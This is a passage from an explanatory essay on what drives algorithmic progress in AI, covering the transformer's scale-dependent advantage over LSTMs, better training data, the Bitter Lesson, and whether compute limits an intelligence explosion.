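The small difference between these exponents means that halving the removable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind corrected this in 2022, using a model called Chinchilla to show that size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to the compute used for notable models in 2023.

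| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. One architecture change accounts for almost three-quarters of the total, close to what the insight explanation predicts. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by modern standards, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than a typical decade of hardware improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the study's projections to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from the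 transformer.

This makes steady progress weak evidence that researchers are steadily having new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a further improvement, mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. These models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, but their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had a new idea.

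The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from small experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 models. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Forethought cites later work in which mixture of experts gives 7-fold or 20-fold gains that increase with scale, so the share of progress that depends on scale may be even higher.

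### Better data

A rival explanation is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model design and one public text dataset for each stage between 2019 and 2025, trained different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data improved efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, while the newest design improved it 3.7-fold.

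Most of the data came from the same source, the public web. In 2019 developers used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they trained classifiers to predict which pages would make a model better. This kind of progress depends more on many trials and a good evaluator than on deep ideas. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this work by testing one dataset after another.

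But the comparison starts in 2019, two years after the transformer, so it leaves out the largest change in design. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought cites a study that found filtering hurts models trained with enough compute. If so, the benefit of better filtering shrinks with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows. Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

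### Jumps and steady progress in other algorithms

Older studies disagree about whether algorithms usually improve in jumps. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered areas such as chess, Go, physics simulation and logic problems. Hernandez and Brown report that she found better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She described the improvements as mostly incremental and fairly smooth over a period of years.

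*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found that improvements to algorithms were rare but sometimes large. It covered 113 families of algorithms, each made up of exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. After its first algorithm, a family improved only 1.44 times on average. Almost half the families barely improved, while 14% improved far more than hardware did.

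The obvious way to arrange *n* items in a tree so that a computer can look them up quickly takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes about *n*³ steps, and Hu and Tucker found one that takes about *n* log *n*. For a million items, Hu and Tucker's method takes about 20 million steps, compared with 10¹⁸ for Knuth's.

Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it changed how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A change that made a program ten times as fast on every input would not count, so their method mostly picks out jumps. Grace instead looked at the performance of whole programs, which also reflects many small refinements. As with transformers, Sherry and Thompson found that better algorithms helped more on larger problems. For inputs of 1,000 items, 18% of algorithm families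 improved faster than hardware, compared with 43% for inputs of a billion.

Recent AI progress shows some sign of a jump too. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability score of leading models had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, a change that came around when reasoning models arrived. However, on simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

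### How the transformer arose

Researchers understood some of the reasons for the transformer before anyone built it. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to fix a known fault in networks that read text in sequence, whose training signal fades as it passes back through many steps. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio identified another problem, that translation programs squeezed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. This seemed to hurt translations of long sentences most. Their solution, attention, let the program look back at every word of the original while it wrote each word of the translation.

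Attention was at first an addition to networks that still read in sequence, which made them slow to train, since each step had to wait for the one before. In 2016, a Google team showed that attention without any sequential reading could judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, built a complete translation system this way. Each word produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares each query with every key and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

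attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of each key and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The network can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics processors. The team had a clear reason to expect faster training.

Many of the Transformer's details came from trial and error. Vaswani and colleagues tried different numbers of attention "heads", which run the comparison several times in parallel, and found that translations were worse with only one head or with too many. They tested two ways of representing word order and found almost no difference. They had only a suspected explanation for why dividing by √*d* helped. Later refinements were often just as empirical. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of Vaswani's co-authors, published a better component for the layers between the attention steps. He did not explain why it worked, jokingly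 crediting "divine benevolence".

Researchers explained some of the transformer's behavior only years after it was introduced. The original transformer's weights had to be changed very slowly at the start of training. In 2020 Ruibin Xiong and colleagues traced this to where the network rescales its internal numbers, and showed that moving that step could make the slow start unnecessary. That year, researchers at OpenAI found that transformers beat LSTMs mainly by making better use of words far back in a long passage. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was about translation and did not predict that the transformer's advantage would keep growing over many orders of magnitude of compute.

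The transformer therefore fits Yudkowsky's definition of an insight because it made a wide range of later problems easier, though its inventors did not foresee most of them. They correctly diagnosed a bottleneck, tried many variations and had a reliable score for comparing them. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that published papers leave out this trial and error and make the work look tidier than it was, and that most such ideas would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive. The number of failed attempts behind the transformer is unknown, so the success rate is too.

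### The Bitter Lesson

The strongest case against building human knowledge into AI is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that 70 years of research had repeatedly followed the same course. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into a program, which satisfied them and helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a general method that could use more compute overtook the program. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced handmade ones.

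Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as compute grows, and that researchers should build in only the ability to make discoveries, not what people have already discovered. Cyc, which relied on hand-entered facts, and AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, are contrasting cases that both fit his conclusion well.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that people still supplied knowledge but had moved it into the design of the networks. For example, standard image-recognition networks treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right because their designers built that in. People also designed attention. Automated architecture search did not find it, and often did little better than picking at random among layers that people had already invented.

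This reply is right about who found the general methods, but it does little to weaken Sutton's claim about which ideas last. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support that claim, since small refinements to the transformer gave modest, fixed gains and the most valuable idea was the one that made better use of more compute. Sutton's lesson counts strongly against the view that an AI needs human-like thought or a huge store of facts, but much less against the view that it needs abstraction, because a general method of learning is itself knowledge that makes many problems easier.

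### Whether ideas can outrun compute

If the best ideas help mainly at large scale, an AI with excellent ideas and a fixed supply of computers may still improve slowly. It would need compute to find out which ideas work, and more to get their full benefit. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other innovations help only larger models. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for later models.

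Forethought adds that compute can partly replace research taste. A new method that scales well may lose to an old, carefully tuned one in a small experiment but win by an unmistakable margin in a larger one. Even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. This suggests that some human discoveries required less judgement than it seems, because growing compute made the right answer obvious.

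The transformer's history is a partial counterexample. Vaswani and colleagues trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it beat the best translation systems of the time. Researchers could see that the idea was good without a giant computer, though they needed one to learn how good it was.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use σ% more of it per worker. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage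 of the other if σ is above 1, but extra labour is useless without extra compute if σ is near 0.

Their basic model gave σ = 2.58. Their alternative model counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments cost more as those models grow. This model gave σ = −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If labour and compute are equally important at first, and AI then provides 100 times as much labour with the same compute, research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero.

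In the growth model, if σ is high, progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of computers when *r* is above 1. With σ below 1, acceleration would also require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and the companies did not publish how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also keeps the number of full-size experiments the same every year, so the alternative model was estimated with almost no real information about what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its result could be badly wrong.

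A laboratory can also experiment on smaller models and predict how the results will change at larger scale. If a run a thousandth of the size gives the right answer, the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this would not change their conclusion. But an AI that kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would steadily loosen the limit set by compute, and insight could probably save the most compute by improving these predictions.

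Data may be easier to improve than architecture under a fixed budget. Epoch AI suggests that better practice tasks for training might be enough to keep progress accelerating, though it expects compute to be a strong constraint. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would probably slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

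The dispute over compute remains open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats research as a set of tasks that cannot fully replace one another and leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work. Epoch AI proposes studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute. A laboratory could do this directly by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing how many of their ideas still work in a full-size training run.
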